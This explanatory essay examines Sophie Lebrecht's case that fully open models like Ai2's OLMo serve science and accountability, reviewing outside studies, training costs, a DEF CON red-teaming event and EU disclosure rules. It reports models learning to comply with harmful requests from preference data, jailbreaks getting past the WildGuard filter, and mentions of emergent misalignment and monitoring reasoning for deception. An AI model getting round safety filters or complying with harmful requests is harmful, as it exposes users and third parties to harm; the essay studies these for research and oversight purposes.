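# Sophie Lebrecht's argument that fully open AI models serve science and accountability

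## Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2 and what a fully open model contains

Sophie Lebrecht is a technology executive and a cognitive neuroscientist by training. From August 2023 to March 2026 she was chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. In early 2024, shortly after Ai2 brought out its language model OLMo, she argued that developers should publish the training data, code and logs behind such a model as well as the model itself, so that outsiders can study why it behaves as it does and help governments judge its safety. (A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and so becomes able to write and to answer questions.)

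Developers choose how much of a model to release. Closed models, including most of OpenAI's GPT models, stay on the developer's computers, and other people can use them only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training and are enough to run it, but the developer usually withholds the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Lebrecht argued for full openness and considered open weights alone insufficient.

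### Career and institute

Lebrecht came to AI from studying "how people perceive images", as she puts it in the World Economic Forum's short profile, *Sophie Lebrecht*. According to The Org's *Sophie Lebrecht*, she studied psychology at Glasgow and finished a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at Brown University in 2011. The next year she co-founded Neon Labs, which used neuroscience and machine learning to pick pictures that would draw visitors to publishers' sites. In 2017 she joined Xnor.ai, a startup that Ai2 had incubated, and eventually ran its strategy and operations. Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and Lebrecht worked at Apple as a machine learning manager until 2023.

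Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher, co-founded Xnor.ai and also went to Apple. He became Ai2's chief executive in July 2023, and Lebrecht joined him a month later.

Lebrecht's job was to run the institute. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the model, lists 43 authors, and she is not among them. *OLMoE* (2024), on a later model in the same family, thanks her in its acknowledgements. She is therefore a good witness to what Ai2 was trying to do, though she has an obvious stake in it. She is a less direct witness on technical questions.

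Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, and it had roughly 200 staff in early 2026. It works on language models, conservation, climate, robotics and health, and its *About us* page refers to exploring "the potential of truly open AI". Allen's company Vulcan funded the institute at first, followed by his estate. GeekWire reported that its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that grew out of Allen's instructions and launched publicly in August 2025. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia also back a five-year, $152 million project at Ai2 to build open models for scientific research. Philanthropy and public money matter to Lebrecht's argument because a nonprofit with no product to protect gives up much less by publishing its training data than OpenAI or Meta would.

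### What came with OLMo

Ai2 released OLMo, short for Open Language Model, in February 2024 in five versions. Four had about seven billion weights each ("7B" for short) and differed in architecture, training method or hardware. The fifth had one billion. Ai2 trained all five on at least two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The weights let an outsider run OLMo on a private machine, look at what happens inside it as it runs, and fine-tune it (train it further). Ai2 released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Any open-weight model offers much the same, subject to its licence. But nobody can read off from the weights which texts the model learned from.

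An outsider needs the training data for that. Ai2's project web page, *Open Language Model*, gives the size of the dataset, Dolma, as three trillion tokens. Groeneveld and colleagues give a more exact count of 2.67 trillion, from 4.4 billion documents. About 82 percent of those tokens come from web pages and 13 percent from computer code on GitHub. The rest come from Reddit posts, scientific papers, out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia, which accounts for little more than a thousandth of the total. OLMo's main training set was a two-trillion-token sample of Dolma. A researcher with the training data can check whether it contains a sentence the model produced or the answers to a test. Ai2 also published WIMBD, a tool for analysing collections of this size.

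The code covers both building the dataset and training the model. To build Dolma, Ai2 filtered documents by language, quality and content, removed duplicates, mixed the sources and cut the text into tokens. An outsider who doubts one of these choices can change it and run the rest as before. Ai2 trained OLMo on two clusters, one with up to 1,024 AMD processors and one with 216 from Nvidia, and by two trillion tokens the two runs scored almost the same. That is decent evidence that the recipe does not depend on one make of chip, but it does not establish reproducibility in the usual sense, because the same team did both runs. Running the code is also expensive, and few university departments have 216 such processors to spare.

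Training logs contain measurements taken throughout a training job, such as the size of the model's errors at each point. Someone who repeats the job can compare their logs with the originals and see where the two runs start to differ.

Checkpoints are saved copies of the model from earlier in training. Ai2 saved one every 1,000 steps, and each step processed about four million tokens, so the 2.46 trillion tokens used to train the main 7B model amount to nearly 600,000 steps and more than 500 checkpoints. The checkpoints are more useful in combination with the training data. Groeneveld and colleagues shuffled the data in a fixed order that anyone can reconstruct, so a researcher who sees an ability appear between two neighbouring checkpoints can look up the roughly four billion tokens used to train the model in between. I know of no way to do this from the final weights alone.

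The evaluations are the tests Ai2 used and the code to run them. On eight standard tests of common sense and general knowledge, the main 7B model averaged 69.3, against 70.5 for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size and 63.0 for Pythia, an earlier fully open model. These are Ai2's own figures, but anyone can rerun the tests. A second suite, Paloma, measures how well a model predicts text from 585 domains, from newspapers to Reddit forums. Ai2 first removed from the training data every document that shared a paragraph with Paloma, because training on test material inflates a model's score. Outsiders can't check that step when a developer keeps its training data secret.

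Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge that Ai2 was not the first to publish all this. Pythia and BLOOM had already come with data, code and checkpoints, and the LLM360 project had similar aims. Other developers released less. Falcon came with part of its data, MPT with a description of its data mixture but not the data itself, and Mixtral with weights and a brief report. OLMo's contribution was to bring a fully open model close to the open-weight models people were using.

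The gap between open weights and full openness remained after that release. GeekWire's *Open weight debate* reports that when OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025, it described their architecture in some detail but said little about the training data beyond its focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the OLMo work, responded for Ai2 that progress also requires open data, transparent training methods, checkpoints and shared evaluations.

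### Olmo 3 and Olmicro

By late 2025 developers were training models in several stages, each with its own data, and a release that covered only the first stage would have left out much of what shapes a model's behaviour. So when Ai2 announced *Olmo 3* on 20 November 2025, it promised the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency. The models came in two sizes, 7B and 32B. Some, called Think, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Ai2 says users can trace this reasoning back to the data and training decisions behind it. An update on 12 December, Olmo 3.1, added two stronger 32B models, one of which was trained for 21 more days on 224 processors.

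Ai2 compared Olmo 3 mainly with open-weight models of similar size. It claimed to have narrowed the gap to the best of them, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, with about a sixth of the training tokens. It did not claim to match the strongest closed models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models until 2026, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were "obviously" far from the frontier in performance, even for their size.

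The newest release in the family, Olmicro, is much smaller. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presented five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with 1,707 checkpoints and the data, code and evaluation results. All five share one recipe, so researchers can see what changes with size. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors, and a complete rerun is therefore feasible for many more laboratories than it was with OLMo. Ai2 also has training software for much larger models, of up to about a trillion weights, which *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presented as one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo.

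### The interview

Almost everything Lebrecht is known to have said about open models comes from one interview about the first OLMo release, Runtime's *AI2's Sophie Lebrecht*. The article is undated, but two details place it in early 2024. The interviewer mentions the explosion of the "last 14 months", which counts back to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the article describes Lebrecht as having returned to Ai2 "last year". The Stack also published the interview, so it can look like two separate ones.

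The interview has five questions, and the answers were edited and condensed. The interviewer summarizes Lebrecht's view as being that the lack of open models is the most important issue in AI. In her own answers, she says the "most important problem" is to advance AI for the common good, in response to a question about whether Ai2 might charge businesses for its technology. She lists models, datasets, training code and training logs as things to open, but does not mention checkpoints. She talks about regulation and safety but does not use the word "accountability". Ai2 used it in November 2026, when it credited openness with moving AI toward "greater transparency and accountability".

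Little else is on record, and no essay, paper or recorded talk in which she develops the argument has surfaced from her years at Ai2. Mostly other people spoke publicly for the institute. Ai2 names Farhadi as its speaker at the Nvidia and Google Cloud conferences in spring 2025, and its *Media center* lists Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, another research leader, for Nvidia's conference a year later. Their statements are fuller than hers and could easily be attributed to her by mistake.

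### The 2026 departures

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that Farhadi was stepping down, and GeekWire reported that Lebrecht was leaving too. Bill Hilf, Ai2's board chair, said that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said, and the board had to weigh whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep up.

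Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, Hajishirzi, Krishna and Lebrecht for its Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own advanced models. Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the team, praised Lebrecht for scaling Ai2's operations and its open-source efforts. By May at least ten former Ai2 people had joined the team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. They included Dirk Groeneveld, the first author of the OLMo paper, on which Hajishirzi was the last author. By August Farhadi was leading the team, Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5*.

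Ai2's funding was changing at the same time. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its overall annual grant with funding that Ai2 would apply for one proposal at a time, and that they expected the new process to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund's spokesperson said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies. Hilf said that all programmes planned for 2026 had full funding. One later grant fits the expected move towards practical uses. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. But Ai2 has not given up on openness, since it plans to publish the training code for that model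 as well, and Olmicro came out the same month.

None of this shows that Lebrecht changed her mind. She had already worked with Farhadi at three organisations, which is enough to explain why she joined him at a fourth, and she appears to have made no public statement about open models since the move. The departures are better evidence about cost. Ai2 could afford to publish everything about a 7B or a 32B model, but its board chair doubted that a nonprofit could keep doing so for the largest models.

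## The claim that openness serves science

Lebrecht told Runtime that people usually understand an invention before they push for its adoption, but that generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) spread before anyone truly understood it. This oversimplifies the history a little. Bayer sold aspirin from 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until John Vane's experiments in 1971. But her worry doesn't depend on the comparison, because even the developers of language models can't fully explain them.

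Lebrecht says that researchers need to understand a model's training data to explain why it behaves as it does. They also need a way to judge its answers, which she calls an open scientific problem. An older AI system might have had to say whether a picture showed a red ball, and anyone could check. A chatbot's answer has to suit the task and the person asking, which is much harder to score. If only a few companies can work on such problems, she argues, too few people will learn how to solve them, so she wants many more researchers to have the whole system.

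The argument depends mostly on the claim about data. If outsiders could explain a model from its weights alone, open weights would be enough for science.

Lebrecht does not mention reproducibility in the interview, but her institute, Ai2, does elsewhere. Ai2's *More than open* says it shares code, weights, checkpoints and tests so that anyone can "reproduce or build upon" its models. *Who gets to understand AI?*, an Ai2 post from July 2026, also describes four outside studies and says that "a fully open model was essential" in all of them. The post does not give the studies' titles, but four papers fit its descriptions. Judging by those papers, the claim is right about one study, half right about two and wrong about the fourth.

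### What the four studies needed

The study that most needed Ai2's data searched it for reworded test questions. Developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and try to keep those questions out of the training data. Their filters mostly look for matching text, so they miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, for items that match a test question in substance but not in wording. They found at least one match for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and for 76 percent of the questions in CodeForces, a harder set. When they applied Ai2's own filter to the matches, it caught about 6 percent of the CodeForces matches and 0.1 percent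 of the MBPP matches.

They then measured how much such items can raise a score. They split MuSR, a reasoning test, in half and mixed reworded versions of one half into ordinary training data, with four versions of each question per 10,000 examples. On the other half, which the models had not seen, Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after the same training without the reworded questions. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the comparison model got worse. They based the rate of four per 10,000 on what they had found for MBPP, since they could find no reworded MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore gives a fair idea of what contamination at that rate can do, but it doesn't measure how inflated Olmo 3's published scores are.

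The training experiment needed only weights, as the Qwen results show, but the search needed the data. Without the search, nobody would have known what dose was realistic. The search also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data Ai2 had used to train a model whose ZebraLogic score it reported. Ai2 has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated would be unfair and would create "a perverse incentive against transparency".

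Contamination does not always raise scores. In tests on Olmo 3, Ai2 found that all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into the data without improving the result. Developers can also search their data for contamination without publishing it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the developers removed 20,671 training samples related to benchmark questions, including paraphrases. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased data inflated one of the model's scores and that routine monitoring did not detect this. Publishing the data gives others a chance to find what the developer missed.

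The study of knowledge cutoffs divides more evenly. A cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends, according to its developer. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted each version. The version a model predicts best shows how recent its knowledge of Wikipedia is. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

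Anyone with the weights can make that measurement, but Cheng and colleagues needed the training data to explain it. They found that more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023, because web crawls pick up many old copies. OLMo was among the models they tested, but RedPajama's data gave the clearest explanation, so the study is better evidence for open data than for Ai2's release. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) has since used OLMo 2's data, and its results suggest that the year a model treats as the present depends on how years and verb tenses occur together in its training text.

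Ai2's claim fails for the study of bias in medicine. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had OLMo write 1,000 short patient histories for each of several diseases. In these histories, 98 percent of sarcoidosis patients and 94 percent of multiple sclerosis patients were women, compared with about 64 and 76 percent of real American patients. The researchers then took the pattern of activity that the word "Male" produces in one layer of the model and inserted it where the model was processing the name of the disease. When they inserted it at double strength or more, every patient was a man.

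The researchers used a similar method on hospital notes from which they had removed any mention of gender. OLMo classified patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the inserted pattern stood for "Female" than for "Male". It did so 8.25 points more often for "Black" than for "White", though that gap varied a lot with the wording of the question.

None of this work involved OLMo's training data, code or checkpoints. Ahsan and colleagues chose OLMo because they could not look inside GPT-4, but Llama would have given them the same access. The training data could have helped them investigate whether the bias came from lopsided medical text, but they didn't pursue that question.

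In the drug-name study, different findings needed different degrees of openness. Drug names have standard endings, such as "-cillin" for one group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and asked ten models about them. The real endings made models more likely to treat the invented drugs as real. This finding needed no openness, since the ten models included closed ones from Google and OpenAI.

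Mo and colleagues then asked how much of what a model seems to know about 653 real drugs comes from the ending alone. They compared the probability a model gives to the right definition for the real name, for an invented stem with the real ending, and for a wholly invented name:

affix score = (p(real ending only) − p(invented name)) ÷ (p(real name) − p(invented name))

A score near 1 means that the ending of a drug's name accounts for nearly all of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug. In a multiple-choice test, Olmo 3 relied mainly on the ending for 120 drugs, and Qwen 2.5 did so for 206. This can lead to mistakes. Olmo 3, for example, attributed the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant, to the antihistamine antazoline. Computing the scores requires access to a model's probabilities, which open weights provide.

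The researchers needed only the weights to find and measure the model's reliance on drug-name endings, but the training data and checkpoints helped explain where it came from. They found that Olmo 3 relied more on endings for drugs that appear less often in its training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.21). The checkpoints showed that it learns the endings early in training and individual drugs later. This fits Lebrecht's argument rather well, since she was talking about why models behave as they do.

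### Tracing behaviour to training data

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has tried to find the individual training examples that cause unwanted behaviour. It studied preference training, a late stage in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the one marked as better. Ai2's preference dataset for Olmo 3 contains about 260,000 pairs, too many for anyone to read.

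Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to forecast what a model will learn from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. Before training, Goodfire runs the pairs through a model and records which of its internal concepts they activate. The forecasts closely matched what the model later learned (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). Preference training on Ai2's data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, and Goodfire traced this to pairs in which the preferred answer played along with a fictional framing and the rejected one refused. Correcting for those pairs removed the problem and kept most of the general improvement. Goodfire only partly fixed two other faults, invented web links and flattery in reply to nonsensical questions about physics. To test the method, Goodfire also planted mentions of goblins in the data,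 which made a model bring up goblins in about half of its answers on unrelated topics. The method found and removed the cause.

When Ai2 publicised this work in September 2026, it described the effects as changes in Olmo. Goodfire says the case studies mostly applied Ai2's data to Llama models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The work therefore needed Ai2's published preference pairs, but it could use another developer's open-weight models in place of Olmo.

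An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, made fuller use of the release. It compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from just before and just after preference training. The later checkpoint complied with certain harmful requests that the earlier one refused. The researchers ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely each matched that change, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the training. Harmful answers fell by 63 percent, with no loss on the general tests. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on the top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 78 percent, which suggests that many of the labels had been wrong.

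This experiment is the best evidence for Lebrecht's claim about data, because the researchers changed the data and saw the behaviour change. They needed the data, the intermediate checkpoint and the training recipe to do it. *Where do LLM values come from?* reports a similar pattern in Olmo 3, where fine-tuning on example answers made the model safer and preference training then made it less safe.

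Other experiments would be impossible with only a finished model. In a study Ai2 describes, Hoyeon Chang, Minjoon Seo and colleagues restarted training from early, middle and late checkpoints, added new facts to the data, and watched the model learn and later forget them.

Lebrecht is one of 31 authors on the paper about OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 launched in April 2025, though an author list does not show what she contributed. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool as a way to trace a model's output back to trillions of training tokens. The tool looks for long runs of words in the model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, then shows the documents that contain them, with the most relevant first. A sorted index lets it search this much text quickly, but it can only do so with access to the training data.

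Ai2 (2025) said OLMoTrace lets anyone trace an answer "back to its original training data". That is true of copied phrases, but a phrase that appears in both the answer and the training data need not be the reason for the answer. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself and got one with the false claim that he worked at Anthropic. The documents OLMoTrace found were unrelated to him and only shared stock phrases with the biography, such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in".

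Small changes can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in code snippets and tried to find the originals. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method. Decisions are even harder to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo 2 and found that only about 1 percent of the matching text was in the judgment itself, while nearly all of it was in the surrounding reasoning and explanation.

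The studies help much less with Lebrecht's red-ball problem, because open data can reveal that a test has leaked but not what a good answer would have been. The researchers often used closed models to decide whether an open-ended answer was acceptable. Mo and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with human readers in 92 percent of 300 cases, and Goodfire used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

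### Repeating the training

Ai2's claim about reproducibility is harder to assess, because no outside team appears to have published a full repeat of an OLMo training run. AMD has released a 1B model based on OLMo, but a related model counts as a repeat only if its makers use the same recipe and data and compare the results.

Cost is only part of the explanation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so a 7B model and two trillion tokens need

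6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

If one processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the job takes around 58,000 processor-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the price Goodfire uses in its cost estimates, the job would cost about $146,000. A cluster of 216 processors would finish in eleven days, and a laboratory with eight would need ten months. A single pass of a 32B model through Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix would cost about $2 million. These figures exclude staff, failed runs and the later training stages.

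So a company or a well-funded university could afford to repeat the first OLMo. It would probably get little credit for reproducing a model that already exists, and researchers can learn more by changing one part of the recipe and rerunning only that. Goodfire did this with OLMo 2, and for comparison it also trained on Ai2's unaltered preference data, which in effect repeated the preference stage. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of the settings used in preference training, uses Ai2's published fine-tuning and preference data as its main recipe. In Ai2's post, Leon Bergen of Goodfire calls the Olmo pipeline "end-to-end reproducible", but his team's experiments support this only for the preference stage. Testing the whole pipeline would be much easier with the small Olmicro models.

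### Whether the findings carry over

One objection is that these studies describe models well behind the best ones. Nathan Lambert concedes this and adds in his farewell post on Interconnects that fully open recipes for post-training are "about as far behind as they ever have been" and are falling further behind. The gap is serious because much of a model's behaviour takes shape in post-training.

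Where researchers checked, the behaviour they found in Olmo usually appeared in other models too. Reworded test questions raised Qwen's scores about as much as Olmo's. Women made up 97 percent of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients and 98 percent of OLMo's. In the multiple-choice test, larger models were more easily misled by invented drug names than the 7B ones. Lambert defends Ai2's work as research infrastructure that lets many people study specific questions about training, more than Ai2 could ever answer alone.

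Open models are less useful for studying abilities they lack. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training Olmo 3 on reworded MuSR questions also helped on a different detective-story test. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on that test before the training, and guessing would give about 24, so its flat score afterwards is weak evidence about whether such training helps. Researchers also cannot use Olmo's data to learn what is in a closed developer's data. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that larger, closed collections contain more reworded test questions than Olmo's, but they cannot check.

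### Whether open data brings understanding

Another objection is that people can have all the data and still not understand the model. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Rosser and Lee describe a more everyday version of the difficulty in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 of Ai2's examples and studied seven habits, among them heavy use of bold type, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit they used several methods to find the examples most responsible, removed the top 10 or 25 percent and trained again. For most habits this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings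 are valid", yet removing the top 10 percent did not make the model say it less. Even after they removed all bold type from the data, the model used bold as often as before.

Refusing harmful requests was the exception, which fits Goodfire's success with the same behaviour. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo learned to act like a typical chatbot in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits. Rosser and Lee used a small-scale form of fine-tuning, so the full process may have different effects.

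This doesn't refute Lebrecht's argument, because she said that researchers need to understand the training data, not that the data would be enough. Rosser and Lee also needed Ai2's data to discover how little the filtering did. Their result is harder to reconcile with Ai2's Olmo 3 announcement, which, as quoted by Willison, said that OLMoTrace lets users see "not only what the model is doing, but why". For most of the habits that Rosser and Lee studied, no small set of documents seems to explain the behavior.

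## The claim that openness makes developers accountable

When Runtime asked Lebrecht about people who wanted regulators to ban open models, she said the people debating policy need to work with scientists and engineers, because nobody yet knows how to evaluate a generative model. Everyone was talking about controlling these systems, she said, when "we first need to even understand how to evaluate them".

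She is right about some kinds of regulation. A rule that limits how often a model may give dangerous advice is useless without a reliable way to count how often it does. But a government can make a developer report accidents or describe its training data without being able to score the model's answers. The difficulty with these rules is checking whether the developer has told the truth.

Accountability is a developer's duty to answer for its claims and conduct to someone who can check them and impose consequences. Lebrecht's institute, Ai2, comes closer to this idea than she does. In July 2026 it wrote that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence "rather than relying solely on a developer's assurances".

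Openness makes a developer accountable only if the developer makes a claim, evidence about the claim is available, an outsider checks it, and something happens if it is false. Full openness supplies much of the evidence and lets anyone with the skill and money check the claim, but it doesn't oblige anyone to check, and it carries no penalty for a false claim. When researchers found test questions in Olmo 3's training data, Ai2 fixed the error because it cared about being right, or at least about its reputation. Pressure on a less scrupulous developer would have to come from a regulator, a customer or the press.

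Openness does not guarantee a clear claim either. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that outsiders can verify or falsify. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, report the same gap in model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. A typical card lists test scores but not the model's purpose. A buyer can't learn from the scores whether the model can replace human moderators on a South African social network, for example. And if a flaw is behaviour outside a model's stated purpose, nobody can show that a model with no stated purpose is flawed.

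### The public test at DEF CON

McGregor, Anoke and Judd worked at the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. In August 2024 their institute and Ai2 invited hackers at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, to find flaws in OLMo. The organizers first gave OLMo a card that stated its purpose. On it they claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard, a second model that screens requests and answers, would stop harmful ones. *To Err is AI*, the organizers' account of the event, calls these claims "intentionally lofty and unachievable" (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024).

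Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports. Most participants questioned OLMo through a web page, then wrote an argument that its answers contradicted the card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide attempts that had failed to expose a flaw. A panel from Ai2 and the institute judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it conflicted with the card. A report earned a bounty if it led to a change to the card. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a guide for the hackers, also describes a way to appeal to the event's organizers.

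The panel sent most reports back at the first stage. Hackers usually prove that software is vulnerable with one working attack, and many did the same here, submitting a single prompt that got a harmful answer past the filter (a "jailbreak"). But the panel wanted evidence of systematic failure, because a language model's answers vary and one bad answer may be due to chance. In an account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one participant describes asking an organizer how a vulnerability differed from a flaw.

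During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. So many jailbreaks then arrived that it stopped paying $50 for them that evening. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel turned down his single failures, and again when it stopped paying for single jailbreaks. But the $50 payments in between kept him going, and he learned to build a systematic case, earning $2,350. In all, the panel paid out $7,400 of its $10,000.

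The clearest result came from a participant with a background in policy research, who noticed that the card seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice and showed that the model readily gave it, some of it wrong or invented. Ai2 changed the card to rule out this use. Lawyers had already filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up, so the warning addressed a known harm. Ai2 had previously ruled out legal advice elsewhere in its documentation, but participants had not seen that page.

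The hackers also found jailbreaks that Ai2's safety programme had not accounted for. Some of the weakness came from the event's set-up. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter set-up would have inserted a refusal automatically. The panel discovered this only while processing the reports.

Ai2 published the changes to the card, and McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. So a claim was checked and the check led to changes, though these were mostly better warnings in the card. Ai2 also helped to judge complaints about its own model, which is normal in software security but falls short of independent judgment.

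Very little of this needed a fully open model, and OpenAI could hold a contest with the same rules. The participants had no tools for attacks that use the weights, and they could not see how the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo. Goldman (2024) recalls in *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* that more than 2,000 people had tested closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, at the same conference a year earlier, in a challenge sponsored by the White House.

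Openness matters more after the contest. According to the CSET account, the organizers began to require submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. Anyone can download OLMo and test it in Korean without asking Ai2. Testers of a closed model depend on the developer's continued permission, which is one reason McGregor and colleagues want policies that protect independent testers.

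### Developers who decline

Ai2 chose to publish its data and submit to the test. Its closed competitors can decline both, so a voluntary system embarrasses the developers who least deserve it. The search of Olmo 3's data identified mistakes Ai2 had made but only raised suspicions about other developers.

Public criticism is a weak remedy. OpenAI's 2025 open-weight release left out the training data. Hajishirzi told GeekWire that the release brought into focus an "unresolved debate over what constitutes meaningful openness in AI". She called for the industry to agree on "deeper, more verifiable standards of openness". She had an obvious interest in a standard that her institute already met, but the complaint was fair because outsiders can't examine unreleased data.

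OpenAI had offered a different kind of transparency. It said it had avoided directly training the models' written reasoning so that researchers could monitor that reasoning for signs of deception or misuse. It also put up $500,000 for people who found new safety problems and promised to publish a set of tests based on the results. These measures could help outsiders check how the models behave, but they could not reveal which texts the models had learned from, and Hajishirzi had no power to make OpenAI disclose that.

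Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. For models already on the market by then, companies have until 2 August 2027. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and the top 10 percent of scraped web domains by volume of content, with a shorter list for small companies. Under the Act's timetable, enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

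The rule covers developers who would never volunteer this information, but it requires them to disclose much less than Ai2 publishes. A newspaper might learn from a list of domains that a developer had copied its site, but a researcher couldn't use the list to search for reworded test questions or to remove suspicious examples and retrain the model. Developers also write the summaries themselves, and under the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should monitor compliance without checking the training data work by work for copyright problems. The Act exempts many open-source models from some other paperwork but not from this summary. Even a developer that has published its entire dataset has to write one, though outsiders can then compare it with the data.

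### Power over the developer

A developer can publish everything and still have little reason to listen to its critics. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that people who discuss "open" AI apply ideas from open-source software that do not fit it. A programmer who dislikes a piece of free software can copy it, change it and offer a rival version, but doing the same with a large language model also takes computing power, data and labour on a scale that few organizations can afford. Widder and colleagues accept that the most open systems allow some oversight and experimentation, but conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that large companies often use the language of openness to strengthen their position.

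Ai2's recent history fits this rather well. Its board chair doubted that a charity could keep paying for the largest open models, and Microsoft then hired several of Ai2's leaders, including Lebrecht. In its July 2026 post, Ai2 asks for "viable pathways for smaller research institutions to build advanced systems" as well as the freedom to publish, and it warns that a few companies could set the field's technical direction.

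The argument weakens Lebrecht's case less than it might seem, because a critic doesn't need to match a developer's resources to hold it to account. The researchers who corrected Ai2's test score needed evidence and a developer willing to respond, but they did not have to build a competing model. Widder and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a dominant company would respond as Ai2 did if it could ignore its critics without consequences. Some outside body has to impose those consequences, and openness gives that body better evidence.

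### Inspection without publication

Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, proposes a different way to be "publicly accountable". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess.

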